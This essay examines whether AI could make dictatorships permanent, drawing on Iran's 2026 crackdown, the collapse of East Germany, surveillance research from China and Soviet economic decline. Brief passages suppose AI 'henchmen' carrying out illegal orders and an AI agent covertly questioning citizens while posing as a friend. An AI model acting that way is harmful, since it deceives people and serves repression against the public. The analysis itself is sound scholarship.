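Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the currency's collapse. According to the UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), the protests reached about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and became the largest since the 1979 revolution. On 8 January the authorities cut off internet and phone service. Security forces carried out most of their killings that night and the next. After 14 January, observers recorded only one more protest that month.

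Nobody has established how many people died. The government's figure, published on 21 January, was 3,117. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) notes that the group had already documented at least 3,428 killings and considered its own count far too low. In late January, the Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating another 17,091, which would bring its total above 23,000 if all were confirmed. By February it had confirmed at least 7,015, which is the firmest minimum. Other estimates range from 12,000 to more than 30,000, but they rest on leaked official assessments, hospital reports and informants whom outsiders cannot check. Even the government's figure is 19 times the number killed in Romania before Ceaușescu fled, though Iran's population is only about four times as large.

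In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every Iranian province, including at least 221 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Amnesty International, cited in the Home Office bulletin, says the shooters were from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), its Basij militia, the police, and plainclothes agents. They fired rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads. The killing began before the blackout. A protester told Amnesty International that IRGC agents inside a Basij base in the town of Malekshahi fired on an unarmed march on 3 January, killing three or four people at once. The regime also reportedly brought in Shia militiamen from Iraq.

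The regular army played only a small part. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026), by Max Margulies and Emily Stranger, notes that the army guarded some sites but that the regime seemed reluctant to send it against crowds. Iran's revolutionaries created the IRGC in 1979 to protect the regime from domestic enemies, and the IRGC's Basij recruits often come through the personal networks of intelligence officials. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei reportedly gave the IRGC charge of the crackdown partly because he feared that police and soldiers would defect, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* (2026).

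Some enforcers reportedly refused orders. One IRGC member told The Jerusalem Post through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for duty on 8 January, and the paper also described a reported death sentence for a young soldier who would not shoot. Israeli television claimed that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had defected. None of this is well verified, and no commander is known to have taken a unit over to the protesters. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, a January analysis by a London defence institute, found few credible signs of high-level defections. It also found little evidence that the regime had needed to rely heavily on its elite units, as it might have if ordinary units were refusing orders.

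Before January, many scholars would have expected an army of conscripts to protect the crowds, since conscripts come from the same families as the protesters. Margulies helped to test this on more than 36,000 days of protest around the world between 1997 and 2015. Conscript armies used violence against protesters as often as volunteer armies did, and governments sent them to protests more often. These results make Romania look more like the exception. The IRGC also had more to lose than Romania's generals, because companies linked to it control roughly half of Iran's oil wealth by some estimates, and few of its officers could expect to keep that wealth under a new government.

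The regime then survived a war. On 28 February an Israeli attack killed Ali Khamenei, and in March the clerics of the Assembly of Experts, reportedly under pressure from the IRGC, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Airstrikes also killed many senior commanders, but Izadi (2026) judged in April that the IRGC could still fight and was becoming more entrenched. Farhadi (2026), in *Iran: From clerical rule to military capture*, quotes one analyst who calls Mojtaba "a purely decorative figure" and another who denies that Iran has become a pure military dictatorship. Golkar (2026), in *Why the IRGC Is the War’s Biggest Winner*, thinks the IRGC is now close to being the state itself, and that Iran's future depends on whether the IRGC stays united.

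On this view, the guards whom the clerics trusted to save them have taken much of the clerics' power without a coup. If that continues, historians using Geddes and colleagues' definition might have to say that a new regime replaced the Islamic Republic in 2026. Little has improved for ordinary Iranians. On 2 December, Shahrokhi (2026) reported in *Iran News in Brief*, an exiled opposition group's bulletin, that the authorities were expanding neighbourhood security operations because they feared another uprising.

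### The last mile

After the 2022 protests, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf law, but the cameras did not keep people at home in January. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) concludes that the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technological control.

Jason Lian, a researcher at Harvard, has since turned this into a general argument in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026). Lian accepts that AI gives dictators unprecedented powers of surveillance, but points out that somebody must still act on what it finds, and that this person can shirk, disobey or defect. The term "last mile" comes from the delivery business, where the final stretch to each customer's door is often the most expensive.

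CNN, quoted in the Home Office bulletin, describes a video that Iran's police released in January. A drone operator looks into apartment windows to find people chanting against Khamenei, and officers then mark the buildings with warning stickers and arrest some of the residents. One drone can search a street in minutes, but the arrests take as long as they always did. HRANA counted 42,324 arrests by 28 January. If each took four officers two hours, which is only a guess, they required more than 42,000 eight-hour shifts, not counting the time spent guarding and questioning prisoners.

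A ruler could respond by using the surveillance on his own enforcers. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that autocrats will use AI to root out officials who leak, delay and refuse to cooperate. The same tools could find soldiers who aim over people's heads, which was an easy way to disobey unnoticed in 1989. This would work well against scattered individuals like those in Iran, but much less well against a whole division, because the ruler would have to send another division to punish it, and that one might refuse too.

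### What machines can already do

A ruler could eliminate the risk of soldiers and police refusing orders only if machines replaced them. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in the *Georgetown Security Studies Review*, lists automated violence among the ways AI could strengthen authoritarian regimes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* that a government staffed by "AI henchmen" might carry out illegal orders more readily than one staffed by people.

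Such machines have come closest to use in war. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters with drones able to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using ground robots and drones but no infantry. People controlled most of those machines from a distance, so soldiers were out of danger but still decided whether to fire.

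Police have automated much less. In 2016, Dallas officers killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot, and in 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian crowds at the Gaza border. A humanoid robot that joined police on patrol in the Chinese city of Shenzhen in 2025 mostly waved at passers-by. In the accounts of January's killings in Iran, the shooters were people with rifles and shotguns.

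Killing is probably easier to automate than policing. A drone can fire into a packed square without identifying anyone, whereas a robot making an arrest must find the right flat, get inside, identify the suspect and bring him out alive. The first dictators to automate their enforcers might therefore still need people to arrest a crowd's leaders but not to massacre the crowd, which would give them a reason to choose massacre.

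### How many loyal people would be enough?

In a 1995 essay, Quinlivan estimated that an outside force needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants to control a hostile population. A home regime can usually manage with fewer, so the ratio is a cautious upper estimate. At that ratio, a ruler of 90 million people would need 1.8 million enforcers, or 1.8 million machines if each machine replaced one person and always obeyed.

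| Machines per human worker | Humans needed | Share of 60 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 180,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 18,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 0.003% |

No army is close to the bottom of this table. In 2011 the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, many of them to study its video. AI can now do much of that work, but people still fuel, repair and load the aircraft.

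With each step down the table, the ruler can be more selective. He would struggle to find 1.8 million people who would shoot their neighbours, but he could fill 1,800 posts with relatives, fanatics and men already guilty of serious crimes. Coup-proofing would also weaken his forces much less, since the machines would fight just as well if their few supervisors were his relatives.

Whether a few refusals could stop the force depends mainly on how easily the ruler can replace those who refuse. Suppose each worker independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing to take part in a massacre. If ten workers must all cooperate, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will block it. If a hundred must all cooperate, at least one refusal is almost certain. But if any 60 of the hundred are enough, refusals will practically never stop the force unless something makes many workers refuse together,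 as the news of Milea's death did in Bucharest. A ruler would therefore want plenty of spare people who could command the machines. Each of them could also turn the machines on him, so he would still face the guardianship dilemma, though with a much smaller group.

The effect of refusing also depends on a person's job. Officers who authorise an attack can stop it at once by refusing. Those who choose targets have less power to stop a massacre, because it requires little target selection. Even in war, their role can become a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom an AI system marked for bombing in Gaza, though the Israeli military disputed this account. At that speed, one willing officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift.

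The mechanics and engineers may be the most likely to refuse, if Paine is right. Almost any government would hire someone who can maintain robots, while a secret policeman who has taken part in killings has no future under the next government. In this way the engineers resemble the professional army that can safely stand aside. A ruler could try to bind them to him by making them take part in the killing, but that might drive some of them away.

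But a strike by mechanics would take time to have an effect. If 2 percent of the working machines broke down each day without repair, half would still be working after 34 days. Even at 10 percent a day, four-fifths would still be working after two days, and Iran's security forces did most of their killing in two nights. The mechanics could bring down a regime that faced months of unrest, but to stop a massacre like that of 8 and 9 January, they would have to disable the machines before the order came.

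## Surveillance and what a ruler cannot know

A ruler whose enforcers always obeyed would still need to know whom to send them after. He would also want to know how many of the people who cheer him would join a revolt. Fear gives people a reason to hide their opposition, and much of the argument about AI and dictatorship is over whether AI could be used to detect it anyway.

### The dictator's dilemma

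The more power a ruler has to punish people, the more reason they have to praise him whatever they think of him, and the less he learns from their praise. His worst enemies have the most reason to sound loyal. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). He thought it leads rulers to overpay the supporters they most need, because they can't tell whose loyalty is real.

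Dictators try to find out what people think by quietly running opinion polls that only officials see and by creating petition systems, as Farrell (2023) points out in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would make them much better at it. He thought the wish to gather all information in one place was a handicap for dictatorships in the twentieth century but could become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first. Farrell replies that software can't easily learn what people think from data in which they conceal it.

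The concealment also misleads the regime's opponents. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one does not hold. In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, and later in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it can hide a regime's weakness even from people who hate the regime, because each of them may believe that most others are content.

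Kuran assumes that everyone has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before they will join. In an example adapted from his, ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. One person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two people to be protesting already. If a policeman then insults one of the people with a threshold of 2, and anger lowers that person's threshold to 1, he or she joins. With two people protesting, the other person with a threshold of 2 joins, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street.

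Even an opinion poll that everyone answered honestly would have given the ruler almost no warning, because the average threshold fell only from 4.7 to 4.6 while the crowd grew from one to nine. The ruler could have prevented the revolt by arresting the lone protester beforehand, or held it to three people by arresting the person with a threshold of 3. The lone protester is easy to find, but the other has never protested and may not know that he ever would.

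### East Germany, 1989

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in 1989, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. It knew the organised opposition well. In June it reported to the party leaders that the country had about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members, around 60 of whom it considered the hard core. It also kept a list of nearly 86,000 people to arrest, intern or watch in a crisis.

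On 31 August 1989 the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another 17 June, the workers' uprising of 1953, was about to break out. One colonel told him that it wasn't, and that they were there to prevent it. The next Monday about a thousand people gathered outside a church in Leipzig. The Monday march there grew to about 70,000 people by 9 October and perhaps 300,000 two weeks later. By then the Politburo had removed the party leader, Erich Honecker. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

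Several events had lowered people's thresholds. Hungary opened its border to the West in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, which showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy. Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the regime. When the police let the march of 9 October pass, the next one looked much safer.

Most East Germans were as surprised by the revolution as their rulers were. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months later, in which 76 percent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

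Repression only partly blinded the East German regime. Stasi reports in 1989 described growing discontent, including among party members, and Honecker later dismissed such reports as little better than the Western press. The regime had a good list of its enemies and a fair idea of the public mood. It did not know how many ordinary people would march once others did, and few of the 70,000 who marched in Leipzig can have been on the list. The Stasi had also helped to prevent any mass uprising for 36 years, so the case does not show that surveillance fails in general.

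### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian, who attributed the Iranian regime's survival in January to violence rather than technology, think AI creates a new problem for surveillance. They call it the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody must decide how high a score should trigger action. If the cutoff is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may come to hate the regime, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

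It is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans ten million people, of whom one in 10,000, or 1,000 people, is a real opponent. It correctly flags 99 percent of opponents (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). It will then flag 990 opponents and 99,990 innocent people:

990 / (990 + 99,990) ≈ 0.0098

So only about 1 percent of the people the "99 percent accurate" system flags are real opponents. If one person in 100,000 is an opponent, the share falls to about 0.1 percent.

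A higher cutoff improves that share but misses more opponents. The figures below assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the lowest cutoff shown is 99 percent accurate.

| Innocent people flagged | Number flagged wrongly | Opponents caught, of 1,000 | Opponents' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,990 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,999 | 941 | 9% |
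| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 825 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 651 | 87% |

Real scores would probably make more innocent people look very suspicious. Even in this simplified example, a ruler who wants to leave nearly all innocent people alone must let about a third of his opponents go.

How much that matters depends on what the police do to the people they flag. A regime could watch them more closely, or it could arrest them all and accept the consequences. Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, close to 1 percent of the population. Most of those arrested had plotted nothing, and the regime survived.

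The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang have come closest to doing this with software. Documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and placed 706 under criminal detention. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have incentives to tolerate many false positives rather than miss anyone. In her view, a backlash depends on what share of the population suffers. The victims in Xinjiang were mostly Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, and most Chinese people never had to fear the camps.

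### Health codes and the end of zero-covid

In Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case, almost everyone suffered. During the pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel, enter a public building or leave home. Some people received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors tried to travel to the provincial capital to protest, many found that their Covid health codes had turned red. An official inquiry later found that local officials had changed the codes of 1,317 depositors, and the authorities punished five of those officials. The public learned from this that a code's colour could depend on politics as well as on the virus.

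In October a man hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacking the covid controls and calling Xi Jinping a dictator. In late November, after a deadly fire in a locked-down city in Xinjiang, crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, which were hard to censor because they contained no forbidden words. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions, but the police kept detaining or pressuring people who had taken part in the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call tightening followed by abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

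The case supports part of the argument. Rigid automated controls, which local officials could misuse, created grievances in places that had little else in common. But the health codes were not designed to predict dissent, and their errors were probably a minor cause of the protests, because lockdowns deliberately confined whole districts, including people whose codes were green. The struggling economy and the spread of the new variant despite the controls also gave the government other reasons to change course. The regime survived with its surveillance system intact, and some protesters told reporters that the police had traced them through their phones.

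### What researchers have measured in China

*To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) provides the best evidence that digital surveillance helps a regime find its opponents. In Xu's theory, a ruler who can't identify the radicals has to keep everyone else content, for instance with welfare spending, so that the radicals have nobody to lead. If surveillance lets the ruler identify the radicals, it becomes cheaper to arrest them.

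Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures, which are groups of counties, had finished this phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Counties with the system then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security, depending on the method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere.

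The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. An average county detained 0.13 political prisoners a year, and the cameras nearly doubled that by adding about 0.1. By 2017 the gap in detentions between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data. The difference matters to the regime's survival, because the danger would have fallen only if there were fewer dissidents left.

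In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other public security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest, so the places with the most AI were often those that had already had the most unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading.

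Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a given place has unrest too. They found that weather favouring unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more police AI, a large but not extraordinary difference between places, reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security.

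These effects are substantial, but the AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other feature of the places that bought AI could explain part of the effects. The study also measures how often local unrest occurred in years when nothing seriously threatened the national government. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

Other evidence suggests that the deterrent is limited. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a rising number of protests even as digital control has tightened. They acknowledge that AI could still be preventing some protests. Chen and Zhan find in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect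 fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying.

Researchers also disagree about whether surveillance makes people resent the state. Carrozza and colleagues think it may erode the public trust that keeps people from protesting. Xu, in a talk listed by Rutgers (2022), argued that digital surveillance deters political participation but is so unobtrusive that it can spread rapidly without much resistance. Cameras do not set neighbours against each other the way East Germany's informants did, when people had to wonder which of their friends was reporting on them.

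### When repression spoils the data

Finding known dissidents is easier than recognising dissent that nobody has dared to voice. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression makes the second task harder for AI, because when people censor themselves, censorship software has few examples of forbidden speech to learn from.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a model from a Chinese social media company. He did this to approximate how China's censors train their software. He found that accuracy fell as repression increased, and that it fell most during political crises, when the regime most needed the software and people suddenly said what they had been holding back.

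Adding more censored posts barely helped. According to Farrell, accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, considers this only a partial remedy, because the coded language people use on Weibo may be quite different from political talk abroad.

If Yang is right, dictatorships get information from free countries that they can't produce at home. A totalitarian world government of the kind Caplan feared would have no free countries to get it from. Its censors could keep archives from before the takeover, but these would become less useful as language and grievances changed.

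Yang and Xu studied different tasks, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether technology solves the ruler's information problem. The police in Xu's counties could learn a lot from where a person had travelled and what he had posted, while Yang's censors had to recognise ideas that people had not yet expressed. A regime may therefore get better at locking up its known critics while learning little about everybody else. It may even learn less, since Xu accepts that more arrests could make people hide their views more carefully in the long run.

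In *AI-tocracy dynamics*, Gomes (2026) shows that the outcome depends heavily on which of these effects is stronger. In his economic model, a regime keeps control by investing in digital surveillance, which can be more or less effective. When surveillance works well, a deeply autocratic regime can settle into a state in which AI keeps advancing quickly, but when it works badly, deeper autocracy comes with declining AI, lower output and lower welfare. Beraja and colleagues have some evidence for the first case. Chinese firms produced about 49 percent more software within two years of winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, including some for commercial customers. But Gomes assumes how effective surveillance is, so his model isn't evidence of whether it works.

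### Would better AI solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian think it would not, writing that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". That is true only if the error rate stays the same and the police act on the first alarm. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would flag only about ten innocent people in a population of ten million.

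A ruler could also investigate people before punishing them. Suppose each person flagged in the earlier example goes through a second check that is also 99 percent accurate, and those who fail it go through a third.

| Stage | Opponents still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Opponents' share | Share if a tenth of false alarms always look guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 990 | 99,990 | 1% | 1% |
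| One further check | 980 | 1,000 | 49% | 8% |
| Two further checks | 970 | 10 | 99% | 9% |

If the checks make independent errors, two of them eliminate almost all the false alarms and miss only 20 more opponents. The last column shows what happens if the errors aren't independent. Every check that uses the same records may flag some of the same innocent people, such as a dissident's cousin or a historian who reads banned books. If these people make up a tenth of the original false alarms, the opponents' share of those flagged levels off at about 9 percent. A useful check therefore has to add new information, for example by interviewing the suspect or following him for a week.

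Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to create a bottleneck. The bottleneck would be modest for a single yearly scan. If each of the 101,000 cases took an investigator one day, about 460 investigators could clear them in a year. The Stasi had about 55,000 full-time staff for every ten million people. But if the system scanned everyone daily and produced a new set of false alarms each time, the police would need over 100,000 investigators. AI that could do a competent investigation for $10 would cost about $1 million a day, which a rich dictatorship could easily afford. Cheap follow-up would also let the ruler use a lower cutoff in the first scan and so miss fewer opponents.

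This considerably weakens the statistical half of the calibration dilemma, and it could weaken the political half too. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, San Diego, told Truex that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so strengthen the system.

More capable AI might also avoid some of the data problem. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the volume of data are not enough to solve it. But his experiment concerned classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to sort posts. A general AI agent trained on most of the world's writing could recognise a complaint about a dictator without having seen many Chinese ones. It could interpret a sarcastic message using what the sender wrote last year, compare it with his purchases and travel, and question him while posing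 as a friend. None of the studies described here tested anything like this.

Having AI read everything a population writes and says would be cheap. If each person produces 10,000 words a day and a model can process a million words for 15 cents, roughly the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025, the cost is about 55 cents per person per year, or about $770 million for China's 1.4 billion people. This excludes the much larger cost of recording and transcribing speech. Even so, a regime could monitor people extensively for far less than the personal AI watchers in *AGI and Lock-in* would cost.

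Such a system would still face the dictator's dilemma. Once people knew that it read everything, they would stop saying what they thought, even in private messages. The ruler would learn less, but his opponents would also have much more trouble finding one another. Xu calls the first the vertical information problem, between the ruler and his subjects, and the second the horizontal one, among the subjects. A ruler might gladly accept not knowing how much people hate him if it kept them from organising. He would then be in danger mostly from events from which everyone learned the same thing at once.

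### What better AI would leave unsolved

People adapt to whatever the police look for. They have used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, left their phones at home and invented new slang faster than censors could update their lists. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this contest to continue indefinitely. Capable AI would shift the balance, though, because if thousands of strangers can understand a code, an AI that reads Chinese well can too. When protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, people understood the meaning without being told. Adaptation would probably protect a few conspirators who trust one another better than it would protect a mass movement, except in the first hours, before the police had decided what to do.

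Officials would also keep distorting what the ruler sees. Local party secretaries have reason to hide protests if their careers depend on calm, or to exaggerate them if they want to seem vigilant. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate how well their products work. AI could help the ruler bypass these people by sending him the raw data. China tried something similar after the SARS epidemic, when it built a system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. But in the first weeks of covid, local officials in Wuhan kept many cases out of the system by controlling what doctors could enter. An AI that read everyone's messages would have been harder to deceive, but somebody would still have decided which messages reached it and what counted as a threat.

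The hardest thing to detect is anger that people share but have not yet acted on. According to Kuran, most of the people who bring down a regime were not opponents a few months earlier. In the calibration argument, by contrast, "real opponent" is a fixed category, and a perfect system would find all 1,000 of them. A perfect scan of East Germany in June 1989 might have confirmed the Stasi's count of 2,500 activists without showing that a revolution was coming.

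An AI might try to estimate everyone's threshold instead. It could learn something from thousands of small protests, but there have been very few national uprisings. Small errors could also matter, since in the ten-person example a change in one threshold made the difference between one protester and nine. Thresholds also respond to events that no amount of domestic surveillance would predict, such as Hungary's decision to open its border.

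A ruler could try to raise the thresholds without measuring them. A marcher in Leipzig was fairly safe in a crowd of 70,000 because the police could not identify everyone. Facial recognition could let the police identify everyone and arrest them a few at a time in the weeks after a march. Many people who would have marched in 1989 would then stay home. But the threat of later punishment frightens people only if they expect the regime to survive long enough to carry it out. Once enough of them think it is about to fall, being on camera matters much less, and a ruler who has silenced everyone may not learn of this belief until people are already in the street.

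## Economic decay and the need for willing workers

A ruler has to pay for his police, his weapons and his allies' privileges, and so far the money has come mostly from other people's work. Communist rulers also tried to direct that work. One popular explanation of the Soviet collapse is that no economy run that way could have lasted.

### What planners couldn't know

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises described one of the difficulties in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), long before the Soviet economy declined. A planner who wants a bridge has to choose between steel and concrete. In a market, he can compare their prices to see which choice takes less away from other uses. Under socialism the state owns the steelworks and cement plants, so nobody really buys or sells what they make. Mises argued that such goods have no meaningful prices, so the planner has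 to guess.

Socialist economists such as Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board would never know enough to do this well. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which warehouse has spare stock. Official statistics leave it out because they lump together goods that differ in quality and location. Market prices put this knowledge to use without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why.

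Soviet managers also had reasons to mislead the planners. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year and has a target of 100. If the manager makes 120, the planners will probably raise next year's target to 120, and he will lose his bonus the first time something goes wrong. It is safer to make 102 and hide the spare capacity. The Hungarian economist János Kornai also described socialist firms as having a "soft budget constraint", meaning that the state covered their losses. A manager risked little by ordering too much steel, but he would miss his target if he ran short. Managers therefore hoarded materials and workers, which caused the shortages they were trying to guard against.

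### The Soviet slowdown

Despite this, the Soviet economy grew for about sixty years. Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* (1988) puts average growth from 1928 to 1985 at 4.2 percent a year. The economy grew from about a quarter the size of the American economy in 1928 to about 60 percent by 1977. Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* ranks the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century.

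Growth then slowed, from 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s to 2.0 percent in the early 1980s. Ofer argues that this was mainly because the government had relied on adding workers and machines instead of using them better, and could not keep adding them so quickly. By 1980 nearly 87 percent of working-age women were in the labour force, the highest rate in the world, so few people remained to recruit. Investment already took more than a quarter of output, and the military took another 15 to 17 percent. Productivity did not grow from 1970 on.

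In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. Unlike Ofer, they attribute the slowdown to Soviet industry being bad at substituting machines for scarce workers. In their account, productivity kept growing at a steady rate, but each new machine added less output than the one before. If they are right, machines that could do a worker's whole job would have relieved the shortage that slowed Soviet growth. On Ofer's account, AI workers would have helped less, unless they also made the economy better at using its resources.

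### Threats, rewards and the strikes of 1989

The Soviet economy had been growing by 2 percent a year, and output was still rising in 1989. Real incomes then fell by a third in four years. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, explains this sudden collapse with a model of a ruler and a worker.

Let *f* be the extra output from hard work, *s* what workers would steal if nobody checked, and *m* the cost of checking. Let *r* be the reward for hard work, *e* what the effort costs the worker, and *p* the punishment for slacking. In the simplest version of the model, the ruler can get hard work only if he can find a reward that satisfies

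*f* + *s* − *m* > *r* > *e* − *p*

Suppose *f* is 100, *s* is 20, *m* is 30, *e* is 60 and *p* is 40. The ruler can afford a reward of up to 90, and workers will accept anything above 20. If the cost of checking rises to 70, the ruler can afford only 50, which is still enough. But if workers then stop believing in the punishment, they will want more than 60, which the ruler can't pay, and they will stop working hard. He could restore their fear by punishing many people, but he would lose whatever those people had been producing.

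Harrison thinks all these costs rose after Stalin. Punishment became more expensive as people became more educated, because sending an engineer to a labour camp wastes more than sending an untrained peasant. Checking became harder as the economy moved from standard goods to varied products and services. Party members did much of the checking, and their share of the adult population rose from under 1 percent in the early 1920s to 9 percent in the late 1980s. Workers also learned more about Western living standards, which made their own rewards look smaller.

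The regime's reputation for brutality hid the problem for a while. When Yuri Andropov tightened work discipline in 1983, people worked harder for a few years. In the summer of 1989, hundreds of thousands of coal miners went on strike, and Gorbachev gave them concessions instead of punishing them. According to Harrison, workers elsewhere concluded that they wouldn't be punished either, and output began to fall the next year.

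The timing fits, but the government was also losing control of its budget, and several republics were breaking away. Harrison doubts that disrupted trade was decisive, because the small republics that depended most on trade did not clearly suffer more than Russia. Nobody can test what would have happened if Gorbachev had sent troops against the miners. Caplan argues on Econlib that by the time Gorbachev understood the danger, only a return to mass murder could have kept him in power, and he was too squeamish for it. Both accounts imply that economic decay made the regime vulnerable but did not bring it down by itself.

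### Regimes that outlast a ruined economy

North Korea's economy failed much more completely than the Soviet one. The country lost cheap Soviet oil around 1991, which crippled its fertiliser plants and farms. The state's food rations stopped reaching many people, and floods in 1995 made the shortage worse. In a standard study, Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that the famine killed 600,000 to one million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population.

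The regime survived. It fed the army and the capital first, took foreign food aid, and for some years tolerated illegal markets where people could feed themselves. Starving people in distant provinces had little strength to rebel, and the generals and officials who could have removed Kim Jong Il still had food.

Caplan explains more generally why such regimes last. Communist states gave people little reason to produce good consumer goods, but strong reasons to do well in whatever the rulers cared about, including the army, the secret police, border guarding, sport and space travel. They were often world-class in these fields. North Korea still fits the pattern. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to the regime stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, probably the largest theft on record. Economic decay seems to endanger a regime mainly when it reaches the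 people and services that protect the ruler, or when he has to keep up with a richer rival.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and oil

Even Kim needed miners, farmers and soldiers. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this kind of need helped to create political rights in Europe, because kings who wanted money and men for their wars had to bargain with the people who could supply them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to modern autocracies such as those in South Korea and Taiwan, which had to educate their workers and gave way to democracy about two generations later.

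A ruler's dependence on people's work does not always bring them freedom. Stalin relied on tens of millions of workers and soldiers but gave them almost no rights. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that many states first built mass schooling after internal revolts, to teach obedience. Workers gain power over a ruler only if they can stop work together, which is why communist regimes banned independent unions.

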